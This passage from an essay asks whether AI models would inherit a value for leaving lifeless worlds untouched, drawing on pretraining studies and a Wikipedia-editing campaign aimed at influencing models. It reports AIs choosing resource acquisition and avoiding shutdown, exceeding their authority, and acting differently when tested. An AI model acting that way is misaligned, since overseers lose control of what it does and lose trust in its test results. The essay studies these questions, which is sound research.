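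A model could also hold back because it stays within the limits people have authorized, but that is not a preservation goal. Such a model would strip the Moon if the right person authorized it, whereas a model that wanted the Moon untouched might exceed its authority to prevent that.

The same distinction applies to the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. A rule against irreversible side effects would make a model more careful about how it carried out a task, but would not give it the goal of keeping distant planets as they are. The rule would probably not hold if the task itself was to make an irreversible change. These documents are also evidence of what developers want from training, which may differ from what training has produced.

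### Learning from stories

If human text did shape a model's values, different texts would push them in different directions. Sullivan wants us to harm no planetary body, while McKay wants us to spread life to new ones. Many plans and adventure stories also present settling space as noble. A model that learned from all of this might acquire both ideals, or only the ability to argue for either.

Stories about the Prime Directive are an especially inconsistent source for a goal of non-interference, because Starfleet's crews so often make exceptions to it. In one episode that Michaud mentions, Captain Kirk leaves a team of sociologists behind to help restore an alien society to a "human form". Anyone who learned ethics from the series might conclude that non-interference is important but can be set aside when somebody sympathetic is in danger. That is close to the version of non-interference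 that seemed most likely to survive reflection, but it is far from an absolute rule.

How people express a value may matter as much as how often they express it. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on writing about animal welfare and measured how ten features of the writing affected the model's reasoning. Seven features, including confident assertion, explicit moral vocabulary and narrative, strengthened its preference for arguments that favored animals. Hedged language and concrete sensory description weakened it. If this held for larger models and other subjects, much of the best nature writing might teach a model little about preservation, because it describes a place in detail and leaves the reader to draw the moral.

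Small amounts of text might still have an effect. *Small edits, large models* (2026) discusses a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced information about the treatment of animals to Wikipedia, which is weighted heavily in the training of many models. It presents 125 edits that might change how a model handles animal welfare as one of the cheapest interventions open to campaigners. Campaigners for space settlement could also edit Wikipedia to try to influence models.

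Writing about AI may have a more direct influence than writing about wilderness. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes situations and behave either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always useful for many different goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. Some scenarios matched the invented documents, and others, which came from textbooks, did not. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action.

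| Training text | Matching scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Post-training reduced the differences but did not remove them. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs. Unexpectedly, the model whose training data included text about badly behaved AIs did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text.

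These results support the view that models take on characters from the text they are trained on, and they are the closest any of the experiments comes to the motives behind instrumental convergence. They also suggest that what people write about AI could partly come true. Writers usually imagine powerful machines spreading through the galaxy as explorers or conquerors, and seldom imagine machines that could spread but stay home. A model predicting how an AI would treat an empty solar system might draw more on those stories than on the Wilderness Act.

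Tice and colleagues are cautious about their findings. Their models were far smaller than the leading ones and could not carry out long tasks, so the scenarios measure which action a model favours in a single exchange. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. The stories also showed AIs behaving well by human standards, for example by respecting their developers' wishes, which an AI could do while mining the asteroid belt for them.

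### What a successor would want

None of these experiments shows what a more capable successor would pursue as a final goal, and none was designed to test models' views on settling space or intervening in wild nature on a large scale. The injured deer case is the closest to a test of intervening in nature, but the deer had been hit by a car, so its injury wasn't natural. To predict that a successor would leave the galaxy alone, we would have to assume that it inherited a preservation value, held that value for its own sake, and applied it to places without life.

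A successor might inherit the value, since some effects of pretraining lasted through post-training in the models that Tice and colleagues made. But they did not try post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks with checkable results, which developers now use heavily. Such training could weaken the model's restraint. An agent that practises long projects will often find that more computing power, money or material helps it finish, and if its reward depends only on finishing, training will favour acquiring them. Developers could counter this by penalizing waste and side effects in the same tasks, though the agent might then learn to be thrifty without learning to want places left untouched.

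Human text gives weaker support for the other two assumptions. Most of the reasons people give for protecting the environment concern health, future generations or the creatures that live in it, as in the German survey. A successor that had absorbed these reasons would have no cause to spare a sterile planet that nobody needed. It might well hesitate to disturb a forest or an inhabited world, and human writing about conquest and self-determination would give it more reasons for restraint there. So human text seems much more likely to produce a value that affects how an agent treats living worlds than one that keeps it out of empty space. Such a value is also likely to be one among many, and other aims could outweigh it.

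A developer could deliberately try to train a model to hold the stronger value. Training on a few hundred documents changed how Qwen3-30B chose in written scenarios about living things, and a developer could write similar documents about leaving asteroids alone. Few developers have a commercial reason to do so, and nobody knows whether the value would last in a system that was good at long projects.

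Researchers could learn more by giving agents a long project in a simulated solar system where lifeless moons would be useful raw material, without telling them whether to use the moons. If an agent left the moons alone even when this slowed its work, and kept doing so after further training on other tasks, that would be better evidence than any survey. The test would still only cover simulated moons, and an agent that could tell it was being tested might behave differently around real ones.
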